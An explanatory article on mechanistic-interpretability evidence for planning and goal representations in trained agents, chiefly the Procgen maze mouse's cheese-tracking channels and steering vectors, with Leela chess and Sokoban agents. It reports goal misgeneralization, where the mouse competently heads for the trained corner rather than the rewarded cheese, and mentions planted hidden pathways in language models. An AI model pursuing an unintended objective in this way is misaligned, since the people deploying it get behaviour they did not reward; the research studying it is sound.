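# Planning and goal representations inside trained game and maze agents: the mechanistic evidence

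## What would show that a trained network plans or has a goal?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers read the numbers a network computes along the way, change some of them, and see what happens. Much of this work concerns language models, but a smaller part concerns networks that play games or solve mazes. Three of these recur: an agent that runs through mazes towards a piece of cheese, the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, and an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Researchers studied them to find out whether such networks plan their moves and whether anything inside them amounts to a goal. Games suit the question because the end states are clear (cheese reached, king mated, boxes on their targets) and anyone can check what a move achieves.

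### Why behaviour leaves the question open

In a simple example, a mouse moves on a board of nine squares, with columns a to c and rows 1 to 3. It starts in the bottom-left corner, a1. A wall fills the centre square, b2, and a piece of cheese lies in the top-right corner, c3. The mouse can reach the cheese in four moves by going up twice and then right twice, or right twice and then up twice.

Suppose a trained network steers the mouse, and the mouse goes up twice and right twice every time. The network may represent the cheese's square and pick the moves that lead there. Or it may contain the rule "go up if possible, otherwise go right", which doesn't refer to the cheese. While the cheese stays on c3, both networks make the same moves, so we can't tell them apart by watching. If the cheese is on c1 instead, the first mouse goes right twice and stops, while the second still goes to c3.

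The real maze agent does something close to this. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent whose training mazes always had the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent goes to it in some mazes and heads for the corner in others.

Testing a network on unfamiliar boards therefore helps only up to a point. A heuristic is a rule that picks actions from features of the present situation without working out what will follow. A network can learn a great many heuristics, and a long enough list of them will imitate a goal on any finite set of test boards. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about Sokoban, where good play and improvement with extra computing time both look like planning but could come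 from complicated heuristics. This is why researchers examine a network's internals as well as its behavior.

### The parts of a game-playing network

A policy network takes in the current situation and outputs a probability for each action. For the mouse on a1, the output might be 70% up, 29% right and 1% for all other actions combined. Many policy networks have a second output, the value head, which estimates how well things will turn out. If the cheese is worth 10 points and the mouse nearly always reaches it, the value on a1 should be a little under 10.

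Those points are the reward, a number the environment returns during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward become more probable. The learning is model-free when the network has no built-in simulator of the board and no built-in procedure for trying out moves. The game-playing system MuZero has both, since it runs a tree search over a learned model of the game. If a model-free network plans, training on reward alone produced the planning.

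Neither the reward nor the value head is a goal in the sense at issue. The reward shapes the network during training, but the mouse does not see it on the board. The value head helps training by providing an estimate for judging how an action turned out. During play, the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues takes the action that its policy output rates highest. A value head can therefore predict success very well without affecting the choice of move.

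An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes one input. The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with the board. In a convolutional network, which repeats the same small calculation at every location, activations form grids laid out like the board, each called a channel. For the mouse, a channel is nine numbers. One channel might hold a large number on the cheese's square and roughly zero elsewhere. Another might be high on a1 and a2, where the mouse will go up, and a third on a3 and b3, where it will go right. Real networks have many more activations. The maze agent has 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations, at the layer that Mini and colleagues examined.

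### Plan, look-ahead, search and outcome target

A plan, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define it, is a sequence of future actions. To say that a network holds one, they ask for more, and call the result a causally represented plan. Write z_t for the network's activations at time t, s_k for a situation that could arise at a later time k, and a_k for the action that the agent takes there. There has to be some simple model m, such as a logistic regression, that meets two requirements:

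- Prediction: on average, a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), so that m can read later actions off the present activations.
- Causality: the match survives editing. If someone changes z_t so that m gives a different answer, the agent's later action changes accordingly.

When the mouse is on a1, two moves before it reaches a3, m should output "right" given the current activations and the square a3. If a researcher then changes the activations so that m outputs the lower route, the mouse should take that route.

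Search is a stronger notion. Under the same paper's definition, a network searches if it generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. The plans may be partial and the evaluation rough. For the mouse to count as searching, the activations would have to represent both routes at some point, each with something like a score, and those scores would have to determine which route it takes.

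Look-ahead, the use of represented future moves to choose the present one, lies between the two. A player who thinks "I give up the knight, the pawn takes it, my rook mates" has looked ahead along one line of play, and may not have considered any other. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from search, its term for comparing several lines. Its experiments test only for look-ahead.

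Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually reserve the word for agents with an explicit model of their world, but this definition doesn't require one as long as the agent predicts consequences somehow. The second condition is the hardest to meet. A network that had memorised "up, up, right, right" for one board, and stored the route in its activations while the mouse walked it, would hold a causally represented plan but fail this condition, because it never predicted where the route leads. The two teams studied Sokoban agents of the same design, so it matters whether a given result supports only the claim that the agent holds a causally represented plan, or also the claim that it evaluates plans by predicting their consequences.

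An outcome target is an internal representation of an end state that the network uses to choose its actions. Either a target or planning can occur without the other. The memorised route is a plan with no target. Conversely, a network could represent the cheese's square in one channel and always move the mouse to the free neighbouring square nearest the cheese. That mouse would follow the cheese to c1, although the network would represent no move beyond the next. A network with both a target and a search for ways to reach it would come close to what the AI safety literature calls a mesa-optimizer.

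### How to read and edit a network

#### Probing

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For the mouse, they would record activations on many boards with the cheese in different places, then fit a linear classifier to predict the cheese's square from those activations. If the classifier is accurate on new boards, the activations contain the cheese's location in a form that a linear classifier can read.

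Probing cannot show whether the network uses the information, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers train the probe after the network, and the probe's accuracy has no connection to the network's own output. He cites experiments in which probes could predict a property even though it was of no use to the networks on their training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the whole field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

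The picture that the maze agent receives includes the cheese, so finding the cheese's location in an early layer is unsurprising. A probe trained to predict future moves might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Small probes are less able to do this, and the smallest that Bush and colleagues used have 160 parameters. They also trained probes on the raw board as a baseline, to measure how much a probe could work out without the network. Jenner and colleagues compared their trained chess network with a copy that had random weights. Their probe predicted the target square of the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on the random one, so most of that accuracy comes from what the chess network learned.

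#### Activation patching

Patching directly tests whether a network uses information in its activations. An experimenter runs the network once with the cheese on c3 and once with it on c1, and saves the activations from the second run. The experimenter then repeats the first run, but overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the mouse's first move changes from up to right, the activations at that place carry information about the cheese's position that the network relies on.

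The result is only as specific as the difference between the two boards. If their walls also differ, the walls may explain the flip. Mini and colleagues, who call the technique resampling, therefore also took activations from other mazes with the cheese in the same place, a substitution that should have little effect. Jenner and colleagues made small changes to chess positions and kept the changes that strongly affected Leela but barely affected a weaker network. This comparison mostly excludes features that any shallow heuristic would pick up.

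Jenner's team reports effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. In one experiment, patching lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size lowers a probability of 50% to about 13%, 90% to 58%, and 99% to 94%. Log odds are convenient because the same fall always divides the odds by the same factor, here about 6.55, whatever the starting probability. But a large fall does not always change the move that the network prefers.

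#### Ablation

Ablation removes part of the computation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see how the network's behavior changes. If zeroing the mouse's cheese channel makes the mouse ignore the cheese, the channel mattered for pursuing it.

A drop in performance after a channel is set to zero may reflect general damage to the network. If the channel's activations are normally around 3, then 0 is an unusual value, and that alone may make the rest of the network malfunction. Comparing the result with other ablations of similar size guards against this, as does a gentler intervention. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the Sokoban network recompute the channel from the current view, which keeps the activations closer to those seen in training.

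The opposite error is to read too much into a null result. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese, and signs that other circuits track it too. Removing one of these channels might therefore change little, even if the network uses it all the time.

#### Steering

Steering changes activations in order to produce a chosen behaviour. The usual tool is a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers to add or subtract. For the maze agent, Mini and colleagues computed one as the activations with the cheese present minus the activations for the same maze without it. They also tried setting a single activation by hand. In Sokoban both teams used the directions that their probes had learned. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out the smallest change that brings a probe's output up to a chosen level α. With h for the activations and p for the probe's weights, the edited activations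 are

h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p).

The edit raises the output h·p to α if it is below α, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The value of α needs tuning, because the agent's behaviour doesn't change if α is too low and becomes random if it is too high.

A steering success rate means little without the rate for arbitrary vectors. When Bush and colleagues tried to steer their agent onto a longer path, vectors from untrained probes of similar size worked about 30% of the time. Even when a probe reads a plan accurately, its direction may work poorly for changing that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier Sokoban probes had put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan, and that edits through those probes redirected the agent less often than edits to the right channels.

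#### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Patching, ablation and steering share the weakness that they may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of how easily this happens. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius r around some centre. Measured from that centre, one board puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Patching the first activation from the first board into the second gives (r, r). Each value occurs normally, but the combination never does, because it lies r√2 from the centre, about 1.4 times the radius.

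Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the difference. In the cases that Grant's team calls pernicious, the edit produces the expected behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. For example, an edit meant to move the mouse's cheese to c1 might trigger a wall detector. The mouse would then go right because up registers as blocked, and the researcher would conclude that the cheese channel works as hoped.

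In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models so that they knew which successful edits depended on those pathways. Measuring how far the edited activations lay from the nearest normal ones did not help identify these edits. On one task, this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on abnormal activity later in the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, also without planted pathways, the figure was about 30% for one deliberately restricted kind of edit on one grammar task.

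Rates from language models do not apply to mazes and chess, but it is probably relevant that the edits most likely to work through hidden pathways were those optimised to produce the desired answer. The game studies mostly use cruder edits, such as copied activations, values set by hand, or directions from probes trained to read moves rather than cause them. This makes the risk smaller, but some remains because researchers tuned the strength of some of these edits.

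### Four tests

None of the papers gives a single checklist for identifying an outcome target. The four questions below are working tests based on the papers' definitions, and they apply to all three agents.

1. Can the end state be read from the activations? This is the prediction requirement of Taufeeque's team, moved from future actions to the end that the actions serve. Probes answer it, or plain inspection of channels. It is the easiest test to pass, especially if the end state is visible in the input.
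2. Does editing that representation redirect behaviour towards the edited end? This is the matching causality requirement, and it calls for patching or steering. An edit that only makes play worse does not count. If the edit puts the cheese on c1, the mouse has to go to c1.
3. Does the network compute the consequences of actions and compare them with respect to the end state? This takes in the middle condition of Bush's team and the definition of search. Look-ahead along a single line meets it in part, since it involves consequences but perhaps no comparison.
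4. Does the representation settle the choice when other tendencies disagree? Mini and colleagues supply the model for this one with their decision squares, the places in a maze where the way to the cheese and the way to the top-right corner part. A representation that steers the mouse only when habit already points the same way explains little of what the mouse does.

An agent must pass at least the first two tests to count as having an outcome target. The third test distinguishes an agent that plans towards its target from the greedy mouse, which steps to the nearest free square. The fourth shows how much of the agent's behaviour the target controls. Most results are percentages of mazes, positions or levels, so an agent can partly pass a test.

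### The three agents

The agents differ in ways that affect how the tests apply. Only the maze and Sokoban agents learned from reward. The chess network learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. It is also a transformer, so it has no convolutional channels, but it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore still examine what the network stores for a given square.

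There are two Sokoban agents in the literature, both using the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) design. The table describes Taufeeque and colleagues' agent. Bush and colleagues' agent receives an 8×8 board as symbols instead of colours and loses 0.01 reward per step instead of 0.1.

| Agent | Size (parameters) | Architecture | Training signal | What it sees | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | 3.5 million | 15 convolutional layers | Reward: +10 for reaching the cheese | 64×64 colour image of the maze | Mini and colleagues |
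| Leela's policy network | 109 million | 15-layer transformer, one position per chessboard square | Supervised learning on tree searches by an earlier model | Current position: a map of the board for each type of piece on either side, plus castling rights and similar | Jenner and colleagues |
| Sokoban agent | 1.29 million | DRC(3,3): three recurrent convolutional layers, each run three times per move | Reward: −0.1 per step, +1 for a box onto a target, −1 for a box off a target, +10 for finishing | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per tile | Taufeeque and colleagues |

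## Does the maze agent represent where the cheese is, and does it use this?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the maze agents for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of agents that stay competent in new environments but pursue the wrong goal there. Mini and colleagues later examined the network of one of these agents and found activations about halfway through it that mark the cheese's position. Overwriting a single one of these activations often sent the mouse somewhere else. The edit fails mostly in the parts of the maze where the mouse also tends to ignore real cheese.

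### Trained in one corner

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of games that generate their levels by algorithm. Each maze fits on a 25 by 25 grid and has no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The cheese can lie anywhere in the original game, but Langosco's team confined it to the top-right corner during training and lifted that restriction in testing.

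Mini and colleagues trained fifteen networks, numbered by the size of the region where the cheese could appear. For network n, the cheese was on a random free square within the top-right n × n squares. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps. None has a memory, so the mouse picks every move from the current picture alone. They mostly studied the n = 5 network.

A mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner itself later ran competently through new mazes to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but appears to pursue a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. Getting stuck in dead ends would instead be a failure of capability.

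Their formal definition compares two explanations for a path τ that the agent takes in testing. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_dev(τ) the probability averaged over policies that don't optimise for anything. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in testing and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. This definition depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether the network represents the corner as a destination.

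If the cheese is always on one square, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earn the same reward, so training gives no reason to prefer either. For the n = 5 network, which was trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region, the rewards differ slightly. Mini and colleagues pointed out when readers discussed their results that a mouse that reaches the region still has to find the cheese in it. Training therefore rewarded this network for noticing cheese, but only cheese near the top-right corner. The n = 1 and n = 2 networks never went after cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. Langosco and colleagues found that larger training regions made the mouse more likely to reach cheese placed anywhere, although it still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

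### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

To find out when the n = 5 mouse chooses cheese, Mini and colleagues ran it through 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes where the cheese lay on the way to the corner, because the mouse faces no choice in those, and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. That left 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a useful predictor has to be more accurate than always guessing "cheese", which is right 71.4% of the time.

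The team tried eleven measurements of each maze, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner. Many of these are nearly the same measurement. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, for example, has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps between them. When inputs overlap this much, a regression can give one of them a misleading weight, or even the wrong sign. The team therefore refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three distances whose sign never changed:

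- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

A larger value of any of the three makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese.

| What the prediction uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Best single measurement: straight line from the cheese to the top-right 5 by 5 region | 77.5% |
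| Steps and straight line from the decision square, without the corner distance | 75.9% |
| Corner distance and steps | 81.7% |
| Corner distance and straight line from the decision square | 81.9% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the corner, but in another it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

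The effect of straight-line distance is smaller but more informative about how the network works. For example, two mazes could both have the cheese ten steps from the fork, but one has it at the end of a long straight corridor, while the other has a corridor that doubles back, so the cheese is just behind a wall. An agent that worked out the length of each route and valued later rewards less would treat the two alike. The fitted model predicts that the mouse goes for the cheese behind the wall more often. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese partly triggers the pursuit, even though the network receives the whole maze as input.

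The effect of straight-line distance is the least secure of the three. Dropping it from the regression lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 mazes, including it did not help in some of the regressions. The path-length effect has better support because the team also compared mazes that differed in path length but not in the two straight-line distances. The mouse was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path was long.

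Mini and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other networks. They fitted the same three distances for each network from n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes per network. In all thirteen, cheese-seeking was less likely when the cheese took more steps to reach and when it was farther from the corner. Straight-line distance from the fork had the expected sign in nine networks, no weight in three and the opposite sign in one. The first two effects therefore look like a general result of this kind of training, while the third may be specific to some networks.

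### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed channel 55 while looking through the channels that the team's cheese steering vector affected most. The channel has positive values where the cheese is and negative values nearly everywhere else. If the cheese is moved left in the picture, the positive patch moves left too. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less inclined towards cheese, with no other visible change in its behaviour.

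The team moved the cheese around, looked at all 128 channels in that layer, and found eleven that track its position. They judged this by eye, with no numerical threshold, so they could have missed channels that encode the position less visibly.

Other researchers' work on the same network suggests that the layer was a good place to look. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected the channels of the first layer and found responses to walls, paths and corners, but no channel specific to the cheese. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes probes for detecting whether an empty maze contained cheese. To do this accurately, a probe needed more than 100 activations at the first point examined after the input, more than 50 at the next, and one at the layer with channel 55, so the network has put the information into a compact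 form by this stage.

### Swapping the channels between mazes

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, their values should be interchangeable between mazes with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this on 200 mazes by patching in the channels' values from a second maze and checking whether the most probable move at the decision square changed.

The agent's action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The difference shows that the network uses the cheese position stored in these channels. The channels probably also carry some information about walls or other features, because the 11% should have been close to zero if they held only the cheese's position.

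Even a perfect cheese-only representation would not give 100%, so the 40% is less low than it looks. A decision square has only two routes of interest, and a different cheese position may well lie along the same one. The new position may also be so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore it. When the team took the channels from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

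A second version of the experiment gave weaker results. On 30 mazes, the team measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares, not just at the fork. When the cheese-tracking channels were given values from a maze with randomly placed cheese, the change was 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so only the cheese-tracking channels showed the expected difference. But even with the cheese in the same place, the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect than the random channels did in either condition, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is less clean than their hypothesis predicts. They suspect that they had picked channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. The average may also hide important changes, because tiny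 changes on many squares can produce the same average as a reversal at one fork.

### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

Swapping channels between mazes also transfers any other information those channels carry. Mini and colleagues ran a more direct test by writing in a false cheese position by hand.

1. Choose a target square and find the matching cell in channel 55. The channel has 16 cells for every 25 squares of maze, so each cell covers a patch about 1.6 squares wide.
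2. Feed the current picture to the network and compute as far as the layer with channel 55.
3. Set the activation in the chosen cell to +5.5. The other 32,767 activations at that layer keep their values, including those that mark the real cheese.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and take a move from the resulting probabilities.
5. After the move, repeat with the new picture and the same edit.

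In many mazes the mouse then walks to the target and ignores the real cheese. The team chose the value 5.5 by trial and error on a single maze, so we don't know whether the network itself uses that value for cheese. Raising one activation in channel 88 has much the same effect, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so the eleven channels are not all interchangeable.

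To measure success over whole mazes, the team used the normalized path probability. Take the shortest path from the start to a target, with t moves, and let p₁ to p_t be the probabilities that the network gives to the correct move at each step. The measure is their geometric mean:

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t).

Normalizing a path's probability by its length makes near and far squares comparable. Suppose a path has four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The mouse follows it without a wrong move with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.324, and the normalized value is the fourth root of that, about 0.75. An eight-move path that repeats these probabilities has a joint probability of only 0.105, but its normalized value is still about 0.75.

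On 13 by 13 mazes, the per-step probability averaged over all free squares was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The difference compounds with each step. Over ten equally likely steps, the chance of a walk without a mistake rises from 1.3% to 2.6%. The mouse can also arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, so it will reach targets more often than these percentages suggest.

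The measure can also err in the other direction, by hiding a failure at a fork. If a path has nine moves with a probability of 0.95 each and one fork where the correct move has a probability of 0.05, the mouse walks it directly about 3% of the time. Yet the normalized value is 0.71, higher than the average for all eleven channels. The low probability at the fork has little effect on the score, although forks are where a target's influence on the mouse most needs to be tested. The change in the most probable move at decision squares is better evidence of that influence.

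### What the gaps imply

Mini and colleagues compared their edits with putting real cheese on the target square without editing the network. The real cheese drew the mouse more strongly than editing either one channel or all eleven. They infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. Editing all eleven channels also worked better than editing one, which fits this inference, since each added channel seems to contribute something.

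Their inference is reasonable, but the gap may overstate how much remains undiscovered. Real cheese changes a patch of activations in each channel, with its own strengths and surroundings, whereas the edit changes one cell per channel to a round number. Some of the gap may exist because the edit targets the right channels but imitates their signal crudely. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Copying all eleven channels from a run in the same maze with real cheese on the target square would separate them better, because any remaining gap would have to come from outside those channels.

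Squares far from the path to the top-right corner are harder to target. In the discussion of the original results, one of the team gave an off-the-cuff estimate of about 50% success for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The measured scores also fall steadily as the target gets further from that path, partly because the mouse rarely visits such squares even without the edit. The edit raised the average score at every distance relative to the unedited network, so the signal has an effect even far from the corner.

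These measurements used mazes with the real cheese removed, so the edit competed with the pull towards the corner rather than with real cheese. The behavioural statistics show that real cheese competes with the same pull, and the mouse neglects it most when it lies far from the corner. The simplest explanation is that the edit supplies only a cheese position, and the later layers weight it as they would real cheese there, giving it little weight if it is far from where cheese was during training.

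The cheese's location can be read from the maze agent's activations, and editing those activations often sends the mouse to the edited location. The agent therefore passes the first test for an outcome target and partly passes the second. When the agent's tendency to head for the corner conflicts with going to the cheese, where the mouse goes depends on the cheese's position.

### Later work on the same network

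*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) examines the competition in the last convolutional layer, just before the part of the network that combines everything to choose a move. It compares pairs of mazes that differ by one wall, placed so that the path to the cheese leads up in one maze and right in the other. Several channels respond strongly to the change. Channel 121 is highly active when the mouse should go up to reach the cheese, and channel 73 when it should go right.

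With the cheese in its training region, these directions are almost always correct. With the cheese elsewhere, they often lead to the corner. At decision squares where channel 73 was highly active, the mouse went right in 98% of test mazes, but the cheese was to the right in only 33% of them, and the corner in the rest. The mouse acts on the signal just as it did in training, although the signal now usually points the wrong way. (Decision squares also tend to be closer to the cheese in the training region, so the contrast with training is probably somewhat exaggerated.)

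The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. General damage to the network would be unlikely to make it better at finding cheese, so this is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, though it is only one of many contributors to the mouse's moves. These results suggest the hypothesis that the middle of the network represents the cheese's position, and that channels near the end push the mouse either towards the cheese or towards the top-right corner, with the larger total deciding the move. Nobody has yet traced the connection from channel 55 to channel 121 to test this.

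*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* found that probes could detect cheese from almost every layer of the network, wherever the mouse stood. But in the later layers, adding cheese to the maze made much less difference once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal, and the mouse's preferred moves changed mainly near the cheese. The network therefore carries information about distant cheese but makes little use of it. These results are correlational, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to ordinary mazes. The experiments used 15 by 15 mazes with no walls, which did not appear in training, and the distance measurements had the cheese in the bottom-left corner, as far as possible from where it was placed in training.

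Trim and Grayston examined single mazes with saliency maps, which show how much each part of the picture contributes to the output. In a maze without cheese, the network gave over 80% probability to going up. In another maze, where up was open but the way to the goal began with a step to the left, it gave 96% probability to going left, so it did not have a fixed preference for up. With cheese in the bottom left, the top-right region showed strongly on the map and the cheese only faintly. To test whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese, they put the mouse there, and the network gave less than 10% probability to moving left, towards the cheese. These examples are hand-picked, but they agree with the statistics from thousands of mazes. Trim and Grayston also tried to group the activations at the layer with channel 55 into recognisable concepts, but the result was unclear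 and neither confirms nor contradicts the findings about the eleven channels.

### Would another network turn out the same?

These findings all concern one trained network. Later papers train new agents on similar tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the cheese-in-the-corner maze with new code, a fixed maze size and randomly placed blocks. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 8 by 8 mazes in which the goal is a coloured shape, such as a red cross, and some mazes also contain a worthless second object. Channel 55 has no special meaning in these new networks, so researchers would have to search each one again for cheese-tracking channels.

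A retrained cheese-seeking mouse might behave the same way in its training mazes but recognise the cheese by a different feature. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned to seek the colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the experiment with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, where training takes little compute. The study concludes that the agents detect the goal through one particular colour channel of the picture, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed could end up with different preferences.

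## Does steering the maze agent change what it seeks or only what it sees?

Writing a false cheese position into channel 55 changes where the network registers cheese, and the mouse often heads there. Mini and colleagues also made two broader edits, which they describe as changing the agent's goals. One makes the mouse ignore cheese, and the other draws it more strongly to the top-right corner. Most of the evidence, however, favours the view that the edits only change what the later layers receive about the maze, while the mouse's tendencies stay the same.

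### Two steering vectors

Both vectors are differences between two runs of the network. Write A(m, c, s) for the 32,768 activations at the layer with channel 55, when the maze has walls m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s. Let s₀ be the starting square and ∅ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector is

v_cheese = A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀).

The team computed it once per maze and then used it on every move. Each time, the activations at this layer become

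A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + α · v_cheese.

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. Other values made no appreciable difference.

Channel 55, for example, normally holds about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere, so its part of the vector is roughly 0.8 in the cheese's cell and close to zero in the others. Subtracting the vector lowers the cheese's cell to about −0.2, like its surroundings, and adding it raises the cell to about 1.4.

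The top-right vector compares two mazes with different walls. Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse heads for the top right more strongly when a path reaches the extreme corner. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, therefore altered a maze to open such a path and left the mouse and the cheese where they were. With m′ for the altered walls,

v_corner = A(m′, c, s₀) − A(m, c, s₀).

The paper's main text reverses this subtraction and describes the altered maze as having no cheese. The appendix and Turner's own account both subtract the original maze from the altered one, which is the order that fits the results.

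### Results on 100 mazes

At the decision squares of 100 mazes, the team measured the probabilities the network assigned to moving towards the cheese and to moving towards the corner.

| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Median probability of the move towards the cheese falls from 0.81 to 0.03 |
| Add the cheese vector | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | The move towards the corner becomes more probable |
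| Subtract the top-right vector | The move towards the corner does not become less probable |

When the team subtracted the cheese vector, most of the probability lost by the cheese route went to the corner route, and the mouse remained about as likely to turn back or stand still. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves incoherent, so general damage doesn't explain the shift.

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector makes the mouse both ignore the cheese and go to the extreme corner. The evidence for this combination comes from example mazes, with no score over all 100.

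Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other fourteen networks that Langosco's team had trained. Before looking, he gave an 80% probability that subtracting it would visibly work on at least seven. He judged that it worked on every network that ever leaves its path for cheese, although the n = 2 network does so too rarely for a clear answer.

### The case for goals that can be turned up and down

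Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines how strongly each one influences its behavior. They draw on shard theory, a hypothesis that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, each triggered by circumstances like those in which it earned reward. The decision-square statistics fit this conclusion well, since the mouse is most likely to pursue cheese that lies near the corner.

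Mini and colleagues think the agent's goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right". In one maze, the unedited mouse settles in a dead end well below the top-right region, with the cheese elsewhere. They write in their forum post that they first dismissed such cases as exceptions, and later took them as a sign of richer goals.

On this view, the cheese vector would set how much the mouse pursues cheese. The paper's appendix proposes that the network tracks a "priority" of going to the top-right corner, and that the other vector raises this priority.

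The team first hypothesized that they were adding and subtracting a general motivation for cheese. Adding the vector should then have made the mouse more eager for cheese, but it didn't. Grietzer suggested instead that subtracting the vector blinds the network to cheese at one place in the image. The paper's appendix largely adopts his suggestion, under a heading which states that subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location".

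### What subtraction does to the cheese signal

On the starting square, blinding is a matter of algebra. Subtracting the vector there gives

A(m, c, s₀) − [A(m, c, s₀) − A(m, ∅, s₀)] = A(m, ∅, s₀),

which is exactly what the network computes when the maze has no cheese. Everything that reaches the later layers passes through this one, so the output is also the same. Any network that responds to cheese would stop responding, whether it has a motive, a plan or a simple rule.

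The equality need not hold on other squares, which is why Mini and colleagues say their result isn't trivial. But the difference may often be small. The layers up to this point are convolutional, so each activation depends on only part of the picture. If that part includes the cheese but not the mouse, the cheese contributes the same amount wherever the mouse stands. So subtraction can differ from hiding the cheese only through activations that depend on both the cheese and the mouse's current or starting square.

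The team compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. In two of the mazes they show, the mouse's moves were practically identical either way. In a third they differed, and the team says this happens in a few mazes. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. The exceptions could come from activations that depend on both the mouse and the cheese, so they aren't by themselves evidence that the vector changes what the mouse seeks.

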